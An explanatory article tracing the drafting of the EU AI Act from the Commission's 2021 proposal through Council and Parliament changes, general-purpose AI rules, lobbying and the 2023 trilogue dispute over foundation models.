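# How the EU AI Act was drafted and passed, April 2021 to July 2024

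## What did the Commission propose, and how did the Council and Parliament change its basic design?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses, attaches conditions to others that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves most AI software alone. It also contains rules, absent from the original draft, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The member states' governments and the European Parliament rewrote large parts of the proposal but kept the basic structure that the Commission had borrowed from product-safety law.

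An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose one. The Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, and the directly elected Parliament then amend the proposal separately. In the Council, the country holding the six-month Presidency drafts compromise texts until the ministers agree on a position, called a general approach. In the Parliament, a member called a rapporteur leads the work on each bill. Once both have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to settle a single text, which both must then adopt. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, and Thierry Breton, its commissioner for the internal market, presented the AI proposal. Gabriele Mazzini, an official in the Commission's digital department, led the drafting. The Parliament's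 two rapporteurs for it were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

### The April 2021 proposal

Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in 2019, as the Commission's incoming president. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and held a public consultation that drew 1,215 replies. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, officials compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. They chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave a negative opinion in December 2020 and a positive one in March 2021, after substantial revision.

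The Commission modelled its proposal on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's system for regulating toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. Under that framework, legislators set broad essential requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer must show that its product conforms, sometimes with a check by an independent certification firm (a "notified body"). It then puts on the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities inspect afterwards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety. Because the proposal followed this framework, it placed most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and required the provider to meet them before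 the first sale.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk. It banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems could enter the market if they met certain requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as a medical device, or if its use was listed in Annex III. The list covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. A third group, which included chatbots and deepfakes, had only a duty of disclosure. All other AI, such as that in spam filters and video games, had no new obligations.

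Under the Commission's proposal, a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs would be high-risk, because the annexes list systems intended for "screening or filtering applications". Before selling such a tool to employers, a software company, as its provider, would have to run a risk-management process that covers foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. It would need training and testing data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any real dataset meets that standard, and the final Act softened it by adding "to the best extent possible". The company would also have to examine the data for bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Its instructions would have to state how well the tool performs on the groups of people it is meant for, and the design would have to let a recruiter override the ranking.

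The company would then assess its own work, with no outside reviewer. Under Annex VI, the provider had to verify that its quality-management system met the rules, that the technical documentation showed compliance, and that the development process matched the documentation. The company would sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark, enter the tool in a public EU database, and keep monitoring it once employers had it. The employer, called the "user" in this draft and the "deployer" in the final Act, had the much lighter duties of following the instructions, monitoring the system's performance and keeping the logs. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the draft gave users no direct duty of human oversight. An employer was therefore not liable for doing little if the provider's instructions required little.

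All of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The Commission defined this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company sells the same ranking software for sorting customer complaints, none of the high-risk duties apply, however capable the software is. The approach suits products with one function, because the manufacturer knows in advance which rules it must meet. It works less well where the seller has a reason to misdescribe the product. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing about the ban on manipulative systems, observed that few vendors would admit to a forbidden intention, and that vendors already market stalking software as child trackers. A vendor could also sell a general tool and leave the customer to configure it. Software with no particular purpose had no obvious place in the scheme,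 and the Council noticed this gap within months.

### Early reactions

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that different risks call for different rules, but they objected to who would check compliance. The Commission's draft set out a lengthy regime of notified bodies for AI, yet among the uses listed in Annex III, only remote biometric identification needed one. Even there, self-assessment would suffice once harmonised standards existed. The Commission hoped to have those standards before the law applied, so the new notified bodies might never have any work. In their view, the real rule-making would move to CEN and CENELEC, two private standardisation organisations that the draft does not mention. A provider that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law, which makes following them cheaper and safer than interpreting the law itself. Consumer groups struggle to take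 part in drafting the standards, and the Parliament has no binding veto over the result. This may be tolerable for products such as trampolines, but standards for AI in hiring or policing would involve judgements about fundamental rights.

The European Commission had defended self-assessment because the sector was innovative, regulation was at an early stage, and auditors were only beginning to build expertise. It could also point to the consultation, where more than half of those who addressed enforcement, especially business associations, preferred self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards. The argument about auditors was fair in 2021, but it supports a temporary arrangement better than a permanent one. The legislators still kept self-assessment for most of the listed uses.

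The other worry was that harmonisation could override legitimate national policy, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned. The Commission based the regulation chiefly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits measures for the internal market. The proposal's first recital (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) ruled out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI unless the regulation explicitly authorised them. A wider definition of AI increases the risk to national policy, because member states may be unable to regulate low-risk software that the regulation covers but imposes no duties on. The Council later added a recital to safeguard general labour law and the protection of minors, and the final Act lets member states keep or adopt rules that are more favourable to workers.

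Industry complained about the law's breadth and cost. Respondents to the 2020 consultation had mostly asked for a narrow, clear and precise definition of AI, and several had warned against overregulation. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, an industry-friendly think tank, calculated in July 2021 that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this figure was a worst case presented as typical. Much of the disagreement was about how many systems would count as high-risk and how much of the required work companies already did, and in 2021 nobody had good data on either.

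### From proposal to negotiating positions

The Council's telecommunications working party began on the text in spring 2021, under Portugal's Presidency. Slovenia took over the Presidency in July, collected written comments from 18 member states, and on 29 November circulated a partial rewrite covering the first seven articles and three annexes. France redrafted the remainder and presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022. Czechia then produced several more versions. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, unanimously backed the last version on 18 November, according to the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted that version as their general approach on 6 December 2022.

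The Parliament started more slowly because its committees disagreed over which should lead. The bill first went to the Internal Market committee, which handles product-safety law, with Benifei as rapporteur. The European Parliament's early briefing *Artificial intelligence act* marked that committee's responsibility as "provisional". The Civil Liberties committee also claimed a leading role because the bill dealt with policing and fundamental rights. In December 2021 the leaders of the political groups put the two committees jointly in charge, with Benifei and Tudorache as co-rapporteurs. The committees for legal affairs, industry and culture received smaller shares of the work.

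The rapporteurs published a draft report in April 2022, and members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the bill. The joint committee vote, planned for the first quarter of 2023, took place on 11 May and passed by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. On 14 June the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), and sent the file to trilogues.

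### The definition of an AI system

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could, for objectives set by people, generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by specialists; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. Because of the third group, the definition covered a lot of ordinary software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses statistics to make a prediction, and a delivery planner that looks for the shortest route uses search.

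One argument for the broad definition of AI was that an unfair hiring tool harms applicants in the same way whichever technique produced it. The proposal also imposed no duties on the use of a spreadsheet forecast unless somebody put it to a listed use. A narrow definition would have encouraged companies to relabel their products to avoid the rules. But the broad definition affected national law and created uncertainty for firms that had never thought of their software as AI.

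Slovenia's rewrite, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added a requirement that the system infer how to achieve its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling", still using the techniques in Annex I. The Presidency wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally regard as AI. A payroll program that applies fixed tax rules would clearly fall outside the definition. The sales forecast is harder to classify, since fitting a line to data is a form of modelling and the annex still included statistics.

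The Czech text of December 2022 deleted Annex I and named only two groups of techniques in the article itself, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also required the system to operate with "elements of autonomy". WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) noted this requirement and called the new definition "slightly narrower". The change was indeed slight, because the statistical group disappeared from the operative text but the recitals listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as examples of machine learning. A bank's credit score based on logistic regression therefore still counted as AI. The text more clearly excluded systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. That distinction is narrow, because people also write the rules of an expert system. In the recitals, the difference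 is that an expert system has an inference engine, which draws new conclusions from the stored rules.

The Parliament dropped techniques from the definition altogether. It took its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), so that companies would meet similar definitions in different countries. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that can generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. Because the article did not require a system to make inferences, it excluded very little on its own, and the Parliament relied on a recital to distinguish AI from simpler software.

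The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, during the trilogues, and the negotiators followed it. The final Article 3(1), which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes in full, keeps the reference to varying levels of autonomy and adds that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It says a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never changes still counts. Inference is the main criterion, and a recital keeps the Council's exclusion for systems based on rules written solely by people.

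| Version | Credit score using logistic regression | Expert system with an inference engine | Payroll program with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Council, December 2022 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Covered | Covered | Unclear from the article, excluded by a recital |
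| Final Act, 2024 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The long argument changed little for these three programs beyond the payroll case. It had more effect on borderline software such as the route planner, which the 2021 list plainly included and whose status under the final text depends on what counts as inference. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) mentions critics who find the Act's definition too broad, but the works it cites date from 2022 and 2023, before the final wording.

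### The high-risk test

The legislators made deeper changes to the other half of the design, the test for high-risk status. Under Article 6 of the Commission's proposal, any AI system with a use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. This rule was simple to apply and hard to evade, but it treated a tool that ranks job applicants the same as one that only converts their CVs into a common format for the same selection process. The proposal let the Commission later add uses within the eight areas, but not remove any.

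Slovenia rewrote the article for clarity but kept classification automatic. The Council changed that a year later in its general approach. It dropped three uses by public authorities from the list (detection of deepfakes by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents), added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and let the Commission delete uses under certain conditions. Its most important change was an exemption for systems on the list. A system would not be classed as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision in question and so unlikely to create a significant risk. The CV converter would probably be exempt, but the ranking tool would not, because a busy recruiter uses its order to choose which applications to read. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, particularly praised the new definition and the new classification,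 but remained "gravely troubled" that the law as a whole would limit the use of AI in Europe.

The Parliament also wanted a filter. In its version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running summary of the file. A provider that thought its system harmless would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. The Parliament based its test directly on the danger to people, rather than on the role of the output in a decision, as the Council had. This test was vaguer, but the notification procedure partly made up for that by involving a regulator early.

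The final Article 6(3) combines the two. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To make this concrete, the negotiators set out four situations, any one of which is enough:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
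- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review;
- it performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four exemptions. Profiling means evaluating people's personal characteristics by automated processing of their data. The first exemption can therefore cover the CV converter, but the ranking tool stays high-risk, as it was in 2021, because it assesses applicants' suitability from their personal data.

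The final Act dropped the advance notification that the Parliament had proposed. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database, but it does not need approval before selling the system. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify the system afterwards, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

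## How did general-purpose AI enter a law built around specific uses?

The high-risk test depends on what a system is for, and some AI has no particular purpose. GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020, could summarise, translate, answer questions and write simple code. OpenAI sold access to it over the internet, and other companies built their own products on it. The Commission's proposal attached high-risk duties to the provider's intended purpose, so a developer that advertised no use listed in Annex III had no such duties, even though its customers could put the model to any of those uses. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, observed that this makes such AI hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared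 classifying it to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

The gap mattered most to companies that built products on other companies' models. Under the draft, a small software firm that built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3 and sold it to employers would be the provider of a high-risk system, so it would have to examine the training data for bias and document the system's development. But OpenAI held the training data and had made most of the design choices. The firm could test the rankings and write instructions for recruiters, but not inspect or correct the underlying model. Engler and Renda (2022), writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies, argued that the problem arose because the draft was written for a linear supply chain, in which one company puts a system on the market and answers for all of it. They described seven arrangements and discussed how the Act might treat each.

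### Three answers from the Council

The Slovenian Presidency's partial rewrite of 29 November 2021 contained the first provision on general-purpose AI, Article 52a. Under this article, selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any requirement of the Act. The Council of the EU explained in a new recital that systems with "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or question answering, should not count as having an intended purpose. Whoever gave the system a purpose would become the provider. The firm with the CV-ranking tool would therefore carry every duty, even if it had not modified GPT-3, and OpenAI would carry none. The Council added in the recital that developers should cooperate with their customers "as appropriate", but a recital creates no obligation of its own.

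France reversed this on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, which covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have to run a risk-management process, govern its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, which depend heavily on the setting where the system is used. The provider would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and give downstream companies the information they needed, subject to trade secret protection. Small and medium-sized enterprises would be exempt.

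One clause in the French text made these duties much heavier than they first appear. Wherever the high-risk rules mentioned a system's intended purpose, the provider of a general-purpose system had to read that as the system's "possible use" as a high-risk system. OpenAI would have had to manage the risks of GPT-3 in hiring, credit, policing, education and every other listed area, even those where it had no customers.

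Article 4c exempted a provider from the duties if its instructions excluded high-risk uses. It had to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exemption did not apply if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The provider also had to act if it learned of statistically significant trends of misuse.

The Czech Presidency kept this structure and postponed the details. Under the general approach, general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only once an implementing act adapting those requirements applied. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt this act, a detailed rule made under the supervision of a committee of member states' representatives. The Council of the EU said this choice would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements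 applied. The Parliament would have had no vote. The Czech text also tightened the rules on misuse by requiring providers to respond proportionately to any misuse they detected, not only to statistically significant trends.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the general approach. ChatGPT did not influence their text, which the ambassadors had already approved. By then, governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year.

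### The argument over the supply chain

Ten industry associations, led by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), responded to the French text on 27 September 2022 by urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether. They objected that the proposals would abandon risk-based regulation, burden harmless tools with retroactive duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet, harm open-source developers in Europe, and slow the adoption of AI (BSA, 2022). In October the US government sent comments on the Czech drafts. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), American officials warned that suppliers may know little about how and in what context their customers use a general-purpose system, and argued that some suppliers would find it impossible to comply with the risk-management duties.

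Supporters of regulation pointed out that customers lack information too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit known for its work on risks from advanced AI, published its own draft of Articles 4a to 4c in May 2022. In the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), developers would have to:

- comply fully with the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and with the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
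- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and check regularly for new risks;
- give safety information to users and others in the supply chain;
- register their systems in the EU database;
- undergo an assessment by a notified body before sale.

FLI's demand for an outside check was striking because the Commission had proposed self-assessment for nearly all the uses in Annex III. FLI wanted stricter verification for GPT-3 than for a program that ranks job applicants. It argued that many products depend on one model, so a bias in a widely used language model could reach hundreds of applications at once. It also noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write rudimentary programs, so even its developer had not known everything it could do. FLI cited ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, to argue that small European firms could not afford to make somebody else's model compliant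 and might find it technically impossible. Although FLI is associated with concern about long-term dangers, its case was rather conventional and relied on foreseeable misuse and a fair division of costs.

Other groups also wanted the law to cover developers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, signed an FLI letter in October 2022. It asked legislators to divide responsibility between developers and users according to their control, resources and capabilities. The Future Society, another AI governance non-profit, took the same position and later proposed duties that would grow with a model's capabilities. In 2023 researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere published a policy brief opposing any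 exemption for developers. The Mozilla Foundation, whose researcher Maximilian Gahntz co-wrote the brief, counted 57 signatories. The signatories wanted models regulated throughout their life cycle, beginning with development.

Both sides were right that the other lacked some information. OpenAI cannot see how a recruiter uses a ranking, and the firm that sells the ranking tool cannot see the training data. This suggests that the law should give each company the duties it can perform, and even some opponents of the Council's text accepted this principle. The German industry association Bitkom rejected both the inclusion of general-purpose AI and the plan to leave the central question to the Commission. But its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022) proposed, as a fallback, that each requirement should fall on whoever could best control the risk, which the companies might settle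 by contract. The remaining disagreement was whether the law or a contract should divide the duties. A contract is more flexible, but a small firm has little power to negotiate with OpenAI or Google, and a statutory duty would not depend on its bargaining position.

### What the lobbying papers show

OpenAI's position became public in June 2023, when TIME obtained documents from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they were concerned that general-purpose systems "would be included as high-risk systems". In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper, which it said policymakers had requested.

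OpenAI made four requests in the paper. It wanted to replace the "sufficient reasons" condition in Article 4c, because a developer that investigated misuse could lose its exemption, while one that avoided looking might keep it. This objection had some merit, although a court could decide that a company has sufficient reasons to expect misuse when the evidence is public, whether or not it has looked. OpenAI proposed instead to exempt any developer that excluded high-risk uses, assessed misuse periodically and took reasonable measures against it. In a draft report published in April 2022, the Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed to classify systems as high-risk if they generate text a reader could mistake for human writing. OpenAI recommended dropping this proposal because it considered the existing duty to disclose AI-generated content sufficient. The other two requests were to let providers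 make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, and to narrow the entries on employment and education so that they did not cover drafting job advertisements or exam questions.

OpenAI got some of what it wanted. The Council kept the "sufficient reasons" condition word for word, but the Parliament removed the proposal on generated text, and both institutions added exemptions for systems that have little effect on a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of EDRi said of the generated-text proposal, "They got what they asked for." The documents show what OpenAI wanted and whom it met, but not why officials or members of the Parliament agreed. Many other companies wanted a narrower high-risk list. In July 2022, two months before the White Paper, the Czech Presidency had already proposed letting the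 Commission delete uses from the list, an idea OpenAI praised.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, went further in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023). It wrote that a "lobby blitz" by large technology companies had succeeded, since both the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. The Council had postponed the detailed duties, but it had refused the industry's request to exclude such systems entirely. The Parliament's delay ended within a few months.

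### ChatGPT and the Parliament's Article 28b

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and Gstrein and colleagues say its popularity surprised EU legislators. The Council had already adopted its position, so only the Parliament could still respond before the trilogues. Its rapporteurs had left developers' duties unsettled in their April 2022 draft report. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022) excerpts an op-ed in which Kris Shrishak and Risto Uuk complained about the omission that year. In spring 2023 the rapporteurs and the other political groups' negotiators agreed on a new Article 28b, which the full Parliament adopted with the rest of its position on 14 June.

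Article 28b applied to "foundation models", a term that researchers at Stanford University had introduced in 2021. The Parliament defined one as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many different tasks. Comparing the Parliament's position with its own, the Council of the EU noted that the Parliament wanted to regulate these models before anyone built them into a system, and that it put the requirements in the law itself. The Council's text covered general-purpose systems and left their requirements to the Commission. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, explained that the Parliament wanted to consider the whole value chain. A developer that finds a language bias early, for instance, can correct it before it is in hundreds of products.

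Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), an analysis by the law firm, sets out the duties. Every provider of a foundation model would have to:

- **Manage risks.** With help from independent experts, the provider had to identify and reduce the harm its model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks that remained.
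- **Govern its data.** It could use only datasets that it had examined for problems such as bias.
- **Test the model.** It had to achieve adequate "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" and test the model extensively during development.
- **Limit its environmental impact.** It had to follow standards, yet to be written, for using less energy.
- **Inform downstream companies.** It had to write technical documentation and instructions that allowed companies building on the model to comply with the Act.
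- **Keep its processes in order.** It had to operate a quality-management system.
- **Register the model.** An entry in an EU database was compulsory.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

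Article 28b would have been a real improvement for the firm with the CV-ranking tool. The firm would still owe the high-risk duties for its own product, but OpenAI would have to examine the training data, test the model and supply documentation. A developer could not avoid these duties by prohibiting high-risk uses, and the article also covered free and open-source models. OpenAI had most feared that foundation models would be classed as high-risk by default, but they were not.

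| Text | What it covered | Developer's duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia, November 2021 | General-purpose systems | None | Not needed |
| France, May 2022 | General-purpose systems that may serve high-risk uses | Most high-risk requirements | Exclude high-risk uses in good faith, or qualify as a small or medium-sized firm |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that may serve high-risk uses | High-risk requirements, after the Commission had adapted them | Exclude all high-risk uses in good faith, or qualify as a small or medium-sized firm with no partner or linked enterprises |
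| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models | Separate duties in Article 28b | None |

OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported a separate category for foundation models. It was less happy with the Act as a whole. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

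### Could developers have complied?

In June 2023, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models compared current practice with the Parliament's draft. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, they identified 22 requirements relevant to foundation models and selected the 12 they could assess from public information. They then scored ten providers' main models from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48 points.

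No provider came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, scored highest with 36. Google's PaLM 2 received 27 and OpenAI's GPT-4 25, while Anthropic's Claude scored 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha's Luminous 5. Providers scored worst on the copyright status of training data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation. Developers of open models tended to disclose more about data and computing resources, while developers of closed models did better on deployment requirements.

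The study measured disclosure more than compliance. A company may have tested its model thoroughly and published nothing, and under the draft some of the documentation would have gone to regulators or customers rather than the public. Companies could have gained many of the missing points just by publishing information they already had. The researchers concluded that providers could feasibly meet the requirements, which counted against the industry's claim that rules for general-purpose AI were virtually impossible to follow.

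### From copyrighted data to all training content

The Parliament's copyright clause required AI developers to provide a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Neither the Commission nor the Council had included a copyright duty for developers. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out. A novelist or newspaper that had opted out usually could not check whether a developer had respected that choice.

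Organisations of authors, publishers and record companies therefore wanted disclosure detailed enough to show whose works a developer had used. Some also demanded payment. Technology associations, including BSA and DOT Europe, replied in November 2023 that the opt-out already dealt with the issue. In DOT Europe's paper *AI Act*, they called the extra rules "out of place" in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and objected that legislators had neither assessed their impact nor consulted those affected. The complaint about procedure was fair, since the clause was added two years after the Commission's impact assessment. But the opt-out would do little for rightsholders if they could not tell whether developers obeyed it.

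The Parliament's wording was also hard to apply. Copyright arises automatically and the EU has no general register of protected works, so a developer that had copied billions of web pages could not easily sort the protected ones from the rest. The negotiators solved this by widening the summary to all training content. Under the final Article 53(1)(d), providers must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of that content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's new unit for enforcing these rules. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. Both duties apply to every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source models that are exempt from other documentation duties.

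Rights holders gained broader coverage than the Parliament had proposed, but less detail than they wanted. A recital describes the summary as comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed" and calls for the AI Office to take account of trade secrets. Developers gained some reassurance because the reference to the opt-out implies that the text and data mining exception can cover training AI models. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) points out that the legislators left payment to a possible future reform of copyright law. The Commission's July 2025 template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but does not require a list of individual works.

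## Why did rules for general-purpose models nearly stop the deal, and where did the 10^25 threshold come from?

The trilogues opened on 14 June 2023, the day the Parliament adopted its position. Spain took over the Presidency from Sweden on 1 July and wanted a deal by the end of the year, because the European elections of June 2024 would interrupt the work. The institutions started far apart on general-purpose AI. The Council had left the requirements for the Commission to write, and the Parliament had written its own in Article 28b.

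By October the negotiators were discussing a tiered system, in which every foundation model would carry some duties and the most powerful would carry stricter ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published that autumn, they considered regular outside vetting and independent audits for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into the top tier. At the trilogue of 24 October the negotiators broadly agreed on the approach, and their staff began work on the wording.

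The staff met on Friday 10 November. France and Germany wanted the whole approach withdrawn, and the Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at zero to 10 per cent. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50 per cent. Tudorache explained that the disputes over models, policing and enforcement were linked and negotiators had to solve them in parallel, so a stalemate on models threatened the whole Act. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December.

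### The French, German and Italian paper

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarised. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, so the law should regulate general-purpose systems and their uses but not the underlying models. Model developers would face mandatory self-regulation through a code of conduct, based on principles the G7 had agreed that autumn. They would publish a technical sheet for each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and authorities could punish a company only after repeated breaches.

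The argument for regulating only uses has some force, because a language model does not harm job applicants until somebody uses it to rank their CVs, and the high-risk rules already cover that use. But rules on uses alone would make the small firm that sells the ranking tool answer for a model it cannot inspect. The three governments partly conceded this when they asked developers to publish bias studies. They differed from the Parliament mainly over whether anyone could enforce such duties.

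Benifei had already said on 15 November that leaving the rules to implementing acts and a future AI body might break the deadlock, but that he did not want to delegate them. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that a weakened or failed Act would count as "a historic failure". In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis objected that the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms. He also asked how a rule could be mandatory without sanctions. That was slightly unfair, since the proposal did allow for sanctions eventually, but a company could have broken the code at least once without penalty. Corporate Europe Observatory added that large technology companies would benefit whether the negotiators weakened the rules,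 dropped them or ran out of time.

### Why the three governments objected

France had a company to protect, Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in May 2023 that raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. In June 2023, two weeks after the Parliament's vote, he helped start an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia. Signatories from some 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and of a productivity gap with the United States.

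Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had recently announced $500 million in new funding. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, told a meeting of French, Italian and German officials and business representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. According to the IAPP, France and Germany argued that the Act would hurt home-grown companies. Italy had no comparable developer, and its reasons for signing are less clear.

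*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, traces the French position to a centralised state that wanted European champions and less dependence on foreign technology. The thesis describes Germany as more cautious and concerned with legal clarity and accountability. That is hard to reconcile with Germany's support for a code without initial sanctions. Aleph Alpha is the simpler explanation for that support.

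Corporate Europe Observatory put more weight on lobbying by large American companies. It counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the Parliament had registered 277 meetings by 12 October, 185 of them with industry. The organisation also obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states, including a 134-page table in which Meta set its own wording beside that of the three institutions.

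The meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access but weak evidence about what happened in November. They exclude meetings with national governments, where the resistance arose, and include meetings with the Parliament, which insisted on binding rules. The companies also disagreed with one another. On 13 October, four days before the tiers became public, Microsoft argued for regulating only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier. American lobbying probably made the governments' arguments more familiar, but industrial policy better explains why France and Germany adopted them.

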